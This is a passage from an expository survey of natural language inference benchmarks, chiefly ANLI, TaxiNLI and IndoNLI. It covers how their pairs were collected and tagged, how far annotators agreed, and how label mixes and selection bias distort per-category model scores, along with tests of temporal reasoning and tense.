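Their other results show that misreading only partly explains the errors. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. In Gemma 3 12B, the "not" weakened retrieval of the original answer even when the model went on to repeat it, but less than in successful cases and too little to change the answer.

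Larger models may do better. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which larger models were no better at negation, or were worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. In Yoon and colleagues' tests of instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3, the share of changed answers rose from 39% with 4 billion parameters to 47% with 12 billion and 63% with 27 billion.

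Training also helps, though a higher score can again be misleading. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one benchmark and tested it on five others. Standard fine-tuning raised the share of changed answers on those five from 47% to 87%, but the model had learned to give the same few replies. When the reply it gave most often was also the original answer, it changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before training. A method that required a stronger correction for more confident answers reached 85% overall and 40% in those cases.

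## Adversarial NLI and its 40 inference types

Stress test designers choose in advance which weakness to look for. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid crowd workers to fool a current model in any way they could. A linguist later tagged each of the 3,200 development pairs in the resulting dataset, ANLI, with the kinds of inference it requires.

### Collecting the pairs

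Each pair went through up to four steps:

1. A worker, the writer, receives a premise and a label, and writes a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees how much probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed.
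4. Two other workers check each pair that fooled the model. The pair counts as verified if both agree with the writer. If only one does, a third worker decides.

Nie and colleagues did this for three rounds. After each round, they added the new pairs to the training data and trained a stronger model for writers to fool next.

| Round | Model to fool | Training data | Source of premises | Verified errors, share of all pairs | Training / development / test pairs |
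|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI, MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 2 | RoBERTa-large | The same, plus round 1 and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 3 | RoBERTa-large | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts of speech, how-to guides | 8.6% | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 |

In rounds 2 and 3, writers faced one of several copies of RoBERTa, chosen at random for each attempt, so they couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The development and test sets contain only verified pairs that fooled the model. The training set also includes pairs that the model labelled correctly.

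The models became harder to fool. On Wikipedia premises alone, the share of verified errors fell from 18.3% to 8.1% and then to 6.9%. The premises average 56 words, compared with 20 in MultiNLI and 14 in SNLI, two earlier datasets.

### Six top-level types

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams and colleagues arranged 40 inference types in a hierarchy with up to four levels.

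| Top-level type | What it covers | Share of pairs in rounds 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Numbers, dates, ages and counting | 40.8 / 38.5 / 20.3 | 32.4 |
| Basic | Related words, comparisons, negation, "and" and "or", idioms, cause and effect, simple logic | 31.4 / 41.2 / 50.2 | 41.5 |
| Reference | Expressions for the same person or thing, facts about names, family relations | 24.5 / 29.4 / 27.5 | 27.1 |
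| Tricky | Changes in who did what to whom, unstated implications, wordplay | 29.5 / 29.1 / 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Reasoning | Outside facts, judgements of what is likely, places or times that contain others | 58.4 / 62.7 / 63.9 | 61.8 |
| Imperfections | Spelling errors, ambiguous pairs, gold labels that the expert rejected | 12.4 / 13.5 / 16.1 | 14.1 |

The shares add up to 205%, so the average pair has about two top-level types. Imperfections are problems with the pair, not skills a model needs.

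A pair from round 2 has tags in four branches. Its premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted contradiction.

| First level | Second level | Third level | Reason for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Cardinal | Age | The reader has to subtract 1978 and 2004 from the current year. |
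| Reasoning | Facts | None | The reader has to know that the year is 2019. |
| Basic | Coordination | None | Both halves of "both... and" have to be true. |
| Tricky | Wordplay | None | One title refers to two films. |

A few tags have a fourth level, such as numerical, cardinal, nominal, dates, for a date in a number that serves as a name.

The gold label for this pair is out of date. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so the hypothesis is now false, and a model that uses the current date will lose a point for a correct answer.

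### Agreement between two experts

A second expert retagged a random sample of 300 pairs to check the linguist's tags. Williams and colleagues report that the two experts agreed 72% of the time on top-level types and 91% on lower-level ones, compared with 50% for chance.

That comparison is too generous, because two experts who both leave a tag off also count as agreeing. If each used a tag on 5% of pairs at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

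κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The published counts are enough to calculate it for each type. They also reveal how often both experts used a tag on the same pair. (The percentages fit a sample of 299 pairs, one fewer than the paper gives.)

| Type | Pairs tagged by first expert | By second expert | By both | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
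| Numerical | 94 | 112 | 86 | 88.6 | 0.75 |
| Basic | 122 | 128 | 79 | 69.2 | 0.37 |
| Imperfections | 44 | 56 | 22 | 81.2 | 0.33 |
| Reference | 88 | 136 | 59 | 64.5 | 0.26 |
| Tricky | 89 | 105 | 44 | 64.5 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning | 176 | 226 | 140 | 59.1 | 0.10 |

Only the numerical type has good agreement. For reasoning, the most common type, the experts' agreement was barely better than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from the tag for outside facts, which the first expert used on 61 pairs and the second on 174. The high agreement figure for lower-level types is mostly due to rare tags. For example, the experts agreed 96.9% of the time on wordplay, but of the 11 pairs that at least one expert tagged as wordplay, both tagged only two.

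A model's score on the numerical category therefore describes a fairly well-defined group of pairs, but its score on the reasoning or tricky category might change considerably if another expert chose the pairs.

The October 2020 preprint by Williams and colleagues instead gives 92% for top-level types and 75% for lower-level ones, based on 200 pairs. These two figures may be swapped, since rare tags usually produce higher percentages.

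### Model scores by type

Williams and colleagues mainly report the average probability that a model gives to the gold label, rather than accuracy. If a model gives the gold label 40% and the other two labels 30% each, its answer is correct and counts as 1 toward accuracy, but only as 0.4 toward the average probability.

They also report entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each label. It is 0 when a model gives one label all the probability and 1.58 when it gives all three labels the same probability. On numerical pairs, the model BART-large had an average entropy of 0.12, about what results from giving one label 98% and another 2%. Yet it gave the gold label a probability of only 61% on average, so it often gave nearly all the probability to a wrong label.

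The published version tests the three original adversaries and five newer models, each trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three ANLI rounds. The newer models' accuracy on the development set ranged from 56% for RoBERTa-large to 63% for ALBERT-XXLarge.

In the paper's main table, the columns for basic, reference and reasoning seem to have the wrong headings. They contain the figures that the appendix gives for reasoning, basic and reference, in that order. The appendix is probably right, because its figure for each type is close to the average for that type's subtypes. The table below uses the appendix's figures and gives two percentages per type. The first is the average probability over all pairs, and the second adjusts for the mix of rounds.

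| Model | Numerical | Basic | Reference | Tricky | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 59 / 56 | 53 / 55 | 56 / 56 | 56 / 55 | 55 / 56 |
| BART-large | 61 / 59 | 54 / 56 | 55 / 56 | 57 / 57 | 58 / 59 |
| XLNet-large | 61 / 59 | 56 / 58 | 57 / 58 | 57 / 57 | 58 / 58 |
| ELECTRA-large | 62 / 60 | 56 / 57 | 55 / 56 | 56 / 56 | 56 / 56 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 64 / 62 | 61 / 63 | 61 / 62 | 56 / 55 | 63 / 63 |

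Before the adjustment, every model scores highest on numerical pairs, but these pairs are twice as common in round 1 as in round 3, and round 1 is much easier for all five models. The adjusted score uses the same round weights for every type. RoBERTa's adjusted numerical score is (1,000 × 73 + 1,000 × 54 + 1,200 × 44) / 3,200 = 56. Its adjusted scores on the five types differ by only about one point, so its apparent strength with numbers and weakness on basic inferences came mostly from the mix of rounds.

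ALBERT still scores low on tricky pairs after the adjustment. There are 893 such pairs, so a gap of seven or eight points is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone. Among the five newer models, tricky is the hardest type only for ALBERT, although the paper's text describes it as the hardest for all models.

The preprint instead reports reference as the hardest type, but that conclusion is doubtful. Its table has the same figures for the three adversaries as the published table, so its "reference" column probably contains the results for basic pairs. Most of its other models were also smaller and assigned the gold label an average probability between 20% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so ranking types by their scores means little.

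Williams and colleagues found that outside facts, coreference, negation and changes in sentence structure were the most difficult of the more common lower-level types. ALBERT assigned the gold label a probability of 56% on pairs that needed outside facts, compared with 66% on pairs that involved a likely event.

### What the numerical pairs require

ANLI has 1,036 development pairs with a numerical tag, compared with 54 quantity and time pairs in the RepEval sample. The ANLI pairs require reasoning that ranges from matching a date to doing arithmetic.

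| Type | Approximate number of pairs | Example | Gold label | Average probability, five newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 600 | A sports shooter was born on 23 May 1978. → She was born on May 23rd. | Entailment | 62 to 67 |
| Ages | 160 | A coach is 63 years old. → He is under 60. | Contradiction | 54 to 62 |
| Ordinals | 160 | A novel takes place in the 17th century. → It takes place in the mid 1600s. | Neutral | 54 to 65 |
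| Nominal (numbers as names) | 80 | Player 37 scored the goal. → A player had the number 37. | Entailment | 58 to 66 |
| Counting | 75 | Mark Leiter and Jonathan Spector founded an institute. → Two men founded it. | Entailment | 50 to 59 |

The date example needs no calculation, but the model still got it wrong. The age example requires a comparison, and other age pairs require subtraction, such as using a cricketer's birth and death years to work out that he didn't die before his fifth birthday. In the ordinal example, a model has to convert "17th century" into the 1600s and then recognize that "mid" adds a detail the premise neither confirms nor rules out.

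Counting was the hardest numerical type for four of the five models and tied with one other type as the hardest for the fifth. Williams and colleagues suggest that counting is hard because it is rare and requires a model to count phrases in the text. The evidence is limited, since 75 pairs leave a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Three of the five models did worse on ages than on ordinals, although Williams and colleagues rank ordinals as the next hardest type.

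Training on ANLI seems to help models reason about numbers in other datasets. Nie and colleagues report that it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the numerical stress test from 62% to 81%. But they first tuned the models on part of that test, so the models may have learned the simple rules that solve most of it.

### The effect of choosing pairs that fooled one model

ANLI's development and test pairs are there because a particular model got them wrong, which makes that model look worse than others. BERT scores 0% on round 1 by design. The distortion also extends to related models, as the test results of Nie and colleagues demonstrate:

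| Model | Training data | MultiNLI, matched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

With the same training data, RoBERTa scores four points higher than BERT on MultiNLI but nearly seven points lower on round 3, where writers were trying to fool RoBERTa. It also scores lower than XLNet on rounds 2 and 3, though higher on MultiNLI and round 1. The round 1 advantage is less certain, because RoBERTa and XLNet tied at 74% on the development set when Williams and colleagues tested them. In the same tests, RoBERTa again trailed XLNet on round 3, by 46% to 51%.

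Selection can also reverse the order of a model's strengths and weaknesses. In this invented example, writers produce 1,000 pairs for each of two inference types and keep only those that fool model A. Model B is the model being studied.

| | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that A gets wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Pairs that B gets wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Pairs that both get wrong | 80 | 50 |
| B's accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | 90% | 80% |
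| B's accuracy on the pairs that fooled A | 20% | 75% |

Model B is better at type X but seems far worse at it on the selected pairs, because its few errors on that type are mostly the same as A's. Similarly, a low ANLI score for ALBERT on a type may mean that it shares RoBERTa's errors, rather than that it makes many errors of that type in ordinary text.

The share of pairs with each type is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how often writers tried that type as well as how often it worked. Numerical pairs fell from 41% of round 1 to 20% of round 3. This fall comes from the new sources of premises in round 3, such as fiction, where only 3.5% of pairs are numerical. Williams and colleagues suggest instead that training on earlier rounds made the models better with numbers, but the numerical share hardly changed among pairs with Wikipedia premises. They report that 39.7% of all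 such pairs are numerical. Subtracting the pairs from rounds 1 and 2 leaves about 80 numerical pairs among the 200 Wikipedia pairs of round 3, or 40%, compared with 41% in round 1.

The verified error rate on Wikipedia premises fell from 18.3% to 6.9% overall, so the steady numerical share suggests that numerical errors fell about as fast as the rest.

Some of what the models learned from ANLI has little to do with inference. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within about three points of the version given both sentences. Either the premises barely helped RoBERTa on these pairs, or they helped on some and led it to wrong answers on others.

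### ANLI and large language models

Madaan and colleagues tested whether NLI datasets are still useful for evaluating large language models. They used SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, round 3 of ANLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the more plausible explanation for two observations. They tested six base models, including Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three models of different sizes from Mistral.

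Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on every dataset except αNLI. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. ANLI was the hardest of the five datasets. The larger models did far better on it than a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. Larger models also outperformed smaller ones on ANLI in both families, whereas on αNLI the 70-billion-parameter Llama did about as well as the largest.

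Doubtful labels explain only part of the missing 30 points. Williams and colleagues' expert rejected the gold label for 2.2% of round 3 pairs and found another label defensible for 7.6%. A model that got all of these pairs wrong could still reach about 90% accuracy. But people may disagree about labels more than one expert's tags suggest. On a set of MultiNLI pairs with 100 human labels each, the largest Llama's accuracy rose from 64% to 70% when Madaan and colleagues replaced the gold label with the majority choice.

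The researchers also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to see when the skill appears. The larger one began to improve on ANLI after training on about 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed BERT after 500 billion.

They knew exactly what data these two models were trained on, so they could look for test pairs that shared a run of eight tokens with it. They found no convincing sign that such overlap raised scores. The check is weak for ANLI because too few pairs had no overlap to allow a reliable comparison. Almost every pair contains a shared run, probably because the premises come from public text.

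The 70% figure is a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026, but researchers still use the dataset. For instance, *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses round 3 to compare prompts whose worked examples differ in length, as its appendix describes.

### Numbers in current language models

Recent studies mostly test numerical skills outside NLI. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) presents NumericBench, which covers six abilities: recognising numbers, arithmetic, finding numbers in a text, comparing them, summarising them and reasoning logically with them. GPT-4 and models from the DeepSeek and Llama families were persistently weak at arithmetic, comparison and logical reasoning.

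The paper suggests several causes, including how models break text into tokens. A model may receive a long number as several pieces, which makes the number's size harder to work out. This would matter less for a pair about $200,000 and $900,000 than for one about two long, similar numbers. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models do better.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tests models on answering questions from documents supplied with the prompt, a task closer to NLI. OpenAI's o3 solved every question that required calculation. GPT-5 and o4-mini usually followed the right steps but made small arithmetic errors.

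Smaller models failed differently. One question gave a company's position in a 2025 ranking and how far it had risen, and asked for its position in 2024. These models picked out both facts but did not combine them to work out the 2024 position. This resembles ANLI's age pairs, where the text also leaves out the number needed for the answer.

The test is small. GPT-5's overall reasoning scores of 87% on the Japanese version and 74% on the English version are consistent with 20 and 17 correct answers out of 23. The Wilson intervals are 68 to 95% and 54 to 87%, so the gap between the languages could easily be due to chance. o3's perfect score on the calculation questions is encouraging but imprecise, because they are only some of these 23 questions.

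A model that calculates well might still fail to notice that two figures conflict, and an NLI label doesn't distinguish the two skills. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tests both with tax problems, scoring accuracy on sound problems separately from detection of contradictions. Six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, return either a number or an empty answer. Each model is run three times to check that the results are stable.

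*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) argues that models hold more information about numbers than their answers reveal. If so, a wrong label on a numerical pair would not prove that the model had misjudged the numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) attributes comparisons to shortcuts tied to particular numbers and units. In that case, a model that correctly compares two weights in kilograms could fail when one of them is in grams, so a numerical test should include the same comparison in several units.

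## TaxiNLI and IndoNLI on time and world knowledge

The ANLI tags describe pairs that people wrote to fool a model. To find out what kinds of reasoning more ordinary pairs require, *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) tagged 10,071 pairs from MultiNLI. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) tagged 650 Indonesian pairs that experts wrote as a test. Both papers use separate tags for time and for world knowledge. The RepEval tags combine time with quantity and have none for world knowledge.

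### How TaxiNLI's annotators chose the tags

TaxiNLI has 18 yes-or-no features. Fifteen are categories of reasoning, and the average pair has about 1.6 of them. The other three apply only to neutral pairs and record whether the two sentences share a topic, a subject or an object. The sizes below come from *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance* (K, Sathe and colleagues, 2021), which reused the data and merged the smaller categories.

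| Group | Category | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical: the sentences differ by a few words | 2,724 |
| Linguistic | Syntactic: one sentence rephrases the other | 2,877 |
| Linguistic | Factivity: the premise takes a fact in the hypothesis for granted | 1,648 |
| Logical | Negation | 1,376 |
| Logical | Boolean: "and" and "or" | 1,601 |
| Logical | Quantifier, conditional and comparative | 1,791 |
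| Logical | Causal | 2,353 |
| Logical | Relational, spatial, temporal and coreference | 2,038 |
| Knowledge | World (facts about people, places and events) and taxonomic (a piano is an instrument) | 602 |

A pair containing a word such as "not" gets the negation tag only if the inference depends on that word. In one temporal example, the premise is "See you Aug. 12, or soon thereafter, we hope", and the hypothesis is that the person was told not to come until December.

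Two annotators without a background in linguistics tagged the sentence pairs after individual training. They first labelled each pair themselves, then answered a branching series of questions, starting with whether they had needed outside information. Neutral pairs got category tags only if the two sentences shared a subject or an object.

The annotators' own labels matched the gold label 86.7% of the time, so for about 13% of pairs the tags may describe the reasoning behind a different label.

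To check agreement, both annotators tagged the same 600 pairs. Their average kappa was only 0.226. Joshi and colleagues also divided the number of categories both annotators chose for a pair by the number that at least one chose. If one chose temporal and world, and the other chose temporal and causal, the score would be one third. The average score was 0.241, which means that the annotators usually disagreed about most of what a pair required, though Joshi and colleagues call this reasonable. Agreement was especially poor for the syntactic, relational and world categories.

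### Strong and weak categories in TaxiNLI

Joshi and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, ESIM and a simple word-counting classifier on the tagged pairs from MultiNLI's development data. They published the category accuracies only as a bar chart. BERT's largest gains over the word-counting classifier were in the lexical and syntactic categories. Accuracy was close to perfect in some categories but weak in others, including world knowledge and temporal reasoning.

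Because the tags overlap, Joshi and colleagues also fitted a regression that uses all of a pair's tags and the lengths of its sentences to predict whether BERT answers it correctly. Syntactic, negation and spatial tags predicted correct answers, while conditional, relational, causal and coreference tags predicted errors. World knowledge had a statistically significant effect, but temporal reasoning did not. The evidence that temporal reasoning itself is hard is therefore weaker than it appears from the bar chart.

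Label shortcuts may explain some of the strong categories, since many syntactic pairs are entailments and many negation pairs are contradictions.

TaxiNLI's main advantage is its size. If the 602 knowledge pairs are spread evenly over the data, about 460 are in the part that Joshi and colleagues used for testing. Suppose a model gets 80% of a category right. The Wilson intervals are:

| Pairs in the category | Correct answers | 95% interval | Width |
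|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 55 to 93% | 38 points |
| 460 | 368 | 76 to 83% | 7 points |

Fifteen pairs are too few to tell whether the model is mediocre or excellent, but 460 are enough to show clearly that it is worse than a model that scores 90%. The interval does not account for the choice of annotator, which matters here as it does for ANLI's reasoning tags.

The taxonomic category lacks this advantage because only 19 of the 10,071 pairs have the tag. Joshi and colleagues mention a sharp fall in BERT's accuracy on these pairs, but one answer changes that accuracy by at least five points.

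### The same categories in a template test

*Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) presents a test based on TaxiNLI's categories, with a few additions. Its 194 sentence templates were filled with names, places and other words to make about 184,000 pairs. The models it tested had been trained on MultiNLI, where BERT scores 84.5% and RoBERTa 90.2%.

| Category | Templates | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) | Example |
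|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 8 | 96 | 100 | Kevin is a politician and Steve is too. → Steve is a politician. |
| Causal | 6 | 70 | 93 | Katherine taught science to Nancy. → Nancy learnt science from Katherine. |
| Negation | 7 | 67 | 67 | None given |
| Temporal | 24 | 47 | 61 | Barbara has a history class then a mathematics class then a seminar. → The history class is the first event. |
| Spatial | 8 | 53 | 36 | Manchester is 67 miles from Pittsburg and 27 miles from Kansas. → Manchester is nearer to Kansas than Pittsburg. |
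| World | 5 | 37 | 68 | Patrick lives in Lahore. → Patrick lives in Pakistan. |

Accuracy on time and world knowledge is also low on the templates, which contain little else that could cause the errors. However, spatial tags predicted correct answers in TaxiNLI and causal tags predicted errors, while the templates show the reverse. RoBERTa gets only 36% of the spatial templates right, about what guessing would give, and 93% of the causal ones.

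The content of the pairs explains much of this. The causal templates mostly use matching verbs, such as "teach" and "learn". Many of TaxiNLI's causal pairs are neutral and depend on a motive that nobody can verify, such as whether Nelson Rockefeller targeted Franklin Roosevelt for political gain. Some spatial templates also require comparing two distances, which is a numerical skill.

RoBERTa's 68% on world knowledge comes from only five templates with 100 pairs each. The model may correctly label pairs about which country a city is in but fail on every pair about Nobel prizes.

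### IndoNLI's 15 tags

IndoNLI has 17,712 pairs with premises from Indonesian news, websites and Wikipedia. Students wrote the training data and one test set. Five of the paper's authors wrote a harder test set to cover a range of phenomena, and tagged each pair with the ones it used. A second expert checked these tags on a sample of 650 pairs.

Mahendra and colleagues tested three models. IndoBERT was pretrained on Indonesian text alone and XLM-R on text in many languages, and both were then fine-tuned on IndoNLI. The third model, translate-train, is XLM-R fine-tuned on a machine translation of MultiNLI instead. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

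The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows what XLM-R would score in each category if its accuracy depended only on the mix of labels. It is based on XLM-R's accuracy on the expert set, which appears to be 57% on entailments, 63% on contradictions and 90% on neutral pairs.

| Tag | Pairs | IndoBERT (%) | XLM-R (%) | Translate-train (%) | XLM-R, expected from labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
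| Word formation | 96 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 65 |
| Reordered structure | 100 | 60.7 | 73.3 | 79.0 | 63 |
| Added or deleted words | 99 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 85.2 | 62 |
| Negation | 75 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 79.1 | 66 |
| "And", "or" and "but" | 38 | 69.3 | 80.7 | 85.1 | 69 |
| Quantifiers | 59 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 71 |
| Numbers | 120 | 45.0 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 69 |
| Comparatives | 51 | 59.5 | 64.1 | 59.5 | 74 |
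| Word meaning | 166 | 58.4 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 65 |
| Idioms | 28 | 59.5 | 69.0 | 78.6 | 73 |
| Coreference | 70 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 67 |
| Spatial reasoning | 37 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 74 |
| Temporal reasoning | 68 | 56.4 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 75 |
| Common sense | 105 | 55.6 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 72 |
| World knowledge | 70 | 67.1 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 75 |

Mahendra and colleagues concluded that the models handle word formation, sentence structure, boolean logic and negation well, but struggle with numbers, comparisons, time, space and common sense. Negation is the only category in which all three models score above 70%. But 55 of its 75 pairs are contradictions, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 73%, more than IndoBERT or XLM-R did. The training data encourages this shortcut, since 80% of the student-written hypotheses containing *tidak* ("not") are contradictions.

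For time, the mix of labels has the opposite effect. XLM-R scored 68% on the temporal pairs, close to its 70% on the whole expert set, but nearly half of the temporal pairs are neutral, the label XLM-R predicts most accurately. With that mix, it should have scored about 75%. The seven-point shortfall suggests a weakness, although sampling error on 68 pairs could easily produce it. The shortfalls for numbers (11 points) and space (17 points) are harder to attribute to chance.

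IndoBERT's temporal score also varied more across runs than its score in any other category, with a spread of 8.9 points. The spread for XLM-R's temporal score was only 2.2 points.

IndoNLI separates world knowledge from common sense, which the GLUE diagnostic set groups together. World knowledge covers named people and places, history, culture and specialist subjects. Common sense covers what almost anyone knows, such as how objects behave and what causes what. IndoBERT and XLM-R scored about ten points higher on world knowledge than on common sense, perhaps because people write down facts more often than they state the obvious. Translate-train, however, scored about the same on both.

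### What a second language adds

Languages express the same category in different ways. English usually negates with a separate word such as "not" or "never", while Swahili can build the negation into the verb, so "I am not singing" is *Siimbi*. K and colleagues translated the TaxiNLI pairs into nine languages and tested models trained for NLI only on English. Accuracy on negation carried over from English better than accuracy in most other categories, except in Swahili. They suggest that the models had learned to match "not" with its counterpart in other languages, but had been exposed to too little Swahili to recognise a prefix that negates the verb. A negation score in English therefore partly measures how easy English negation is to spot.

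Their comparison of two models also suggests a difference between logic and knowledge. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in points, from English to the other languages. XLM-R was trained on much more text in those languages than multilingual BERT was.

| Category | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 18.4 | 8.1 |
| Boolean | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Knowledge | 11.6 | 10.5 |

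With more text, the loss on negation fell by more than half, but the loss on knowledge barely changed. Multilingual BERT's loss on knowledge was already the smallest of its nine losses, though, so it had less room to fall.

Translation can also change the reasoning a pair seems to need. Native speakers re-tagged 200 of the translated pairs, and 32% to 44% of the English tags were missing, depending on the language. Some of the differences came from bad translations and others from the annotators' habits. The pair "I'm from New York" and "I'm from Texas" was translated perfectly, but the English annotator had chosen world knowledge, while the Swahili annotator thought of the distance between the two places and chose spatial reasoning.

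IndoNLI avoids translation errors because Indonesians wrote its test pairs about Indonesian subjects. Training on translated MultiNLI instead of IndoNLI improved XLM-R in 12 of the 15 categories, but lowered its accuracy on world knowledge from 73% to 69%. This may be because pairs written from American sources don't prepare a model well for questions about Indonesian football and local elections. That explanation is a guess, since the loss is only about three answers out of 70.

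### Order, duration and tense

A single tag for time covers at least three skills:

| Skill | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Ana moved to Rome after she finished her degree. | Ana finished her degree before moving to Rome. | Entailment |
| Duration | The meeting ran from nine to eleven. | The meeting took half an hour. | Contradiction |
| Tense and aspect | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Neutral |

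TaxiNLI and IndoNLI both put the order and duration of events under one tag. Their temporal tags mostly don't cover tense and aspect (whether a verb presents an action as finished or under way). Indonesian verbs don't change with tense, so an Indonesian test of this skill would have to use separate words such as *sudah* ("already").

Researchers have studied the order of events most. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that models often give incompatible answers, such as placing one event both before and after another. They improved accuracy on several datasets by having the model also answer altered versions of the question and then make its answers consistent.

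Some models now rarely contradict themselves about the order of events, but all still make mistakes about it. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 short narratives with a median of 17 events. Five models had to state how every event relates in time to every other, using 13 relations such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of the five, contradicted itself on only 0.3% of the event pairs it answered in both directions, compared with 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash, but a quarter of its answers were wrong. Changing the models' answers as little as possible to make them logically consistent improved accuracy on those answers by at most 2.5 points.

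DeepSeek was right on 75% of the relations it gave, while always answering "before" would have scored 59% on the same ones. DeepSeek did best on "before" and "after", and fairly well when one event happened during another. No model reliably recognised events that partly overlap.

The models also had difficulty with flashbacks, as when a story mentions late on that somebody had been shortlisted in July, before an interview described earlier. When both the text and the prompt's list of events put the later event first, DeepSeek's accuracy on before-and-after pairs fell from over 90% to 74%. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy was similarly low, at 71%. Neither model lost much accuracy when only the text or only the list was out of order.

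The models' overall scores were much lower than these figures, largely because of formatting. Each model had to write its answers as a grid, and one extra or missing symbol made a whole row unusable. DeepSeek lost 40% of its answers this way or by leaving them out, so it scored below the "always before" strategy. A program that read the grids more leniently recovered most of the lost answers and raised DeepSeek's score to match that strategy's. Without this check, a reader could mistake formatting errors in long grids for poor reasoning about time.

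The remaining errors are also uncertain. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each model once and haven't measured how well people agree on the relations. Their gold labels are logically impossible in 32 narratives. The five models are inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better.

Durations have had less attention, and none of these studies scores them separately. Reasoning about a duration can require arithmetic, as with the meeting above, or knowledge of how long things usually take. A low score on a tag that mixes durations with other items can't show which of the two a model lacks, or whether it lacks either.

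### When "was building" becomes "built"

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) directly tests how models handle tense and aspect. Someone who was running has run, but someone who was building a gazebo may never have finished it. Ma and Miyao wrote 100 pairs for each of four conditions and tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Accuracy, lowest to highest (%) |
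|---|---|---|---|
| Some athletes were running on a track. | Some athletes ran on a track. | Entailment | 97 to 100 |
| Some athletes were running on a track until hail interrupted them. | Some athletes ran on a track. | Entailment | 85 to 98 |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Neutral | 0 to 47 |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the unfinished frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Contradiction | 3 to 47 |

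Six of the seven models scored 6% or less in the third row. They treated nearly every action in progress as complete, which also explains their high scores in the first row.

The fourth row is more troubling, because the premise describes the failure. The accuracy figures count "neutral" as wrong, which is a little harsh, since the carpenter might have started again. But it is hard to defend answering "entailment", as the models did for between 46% and 75% of these pairs.

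Instructions mostly shifted the errors from one kind of action to another. When the prompt required Llama 3.1 to come up with three ways the action might have been interrupted, the model switched from treating almost all actions as finished to treating almost all as unfinished. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 97% on unfinished projects such as the gazebo but fell from 98% to 0% on simple activities such as running.

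Larger models did better without such instructions. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, treated every project as finished, while the 32-billion-parameter version gave the right answer for 91% of them. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Missing knowledge and misplaced knowledge

On pairs that require world knowledge, a model may miss an entailment because it lacks a fact, such as that Lahore is in Pakistan. It may also make the opposite error and rely on something that is usually true but that the premise doesn't support. More knowledge would fix the first error but could make the second more common.

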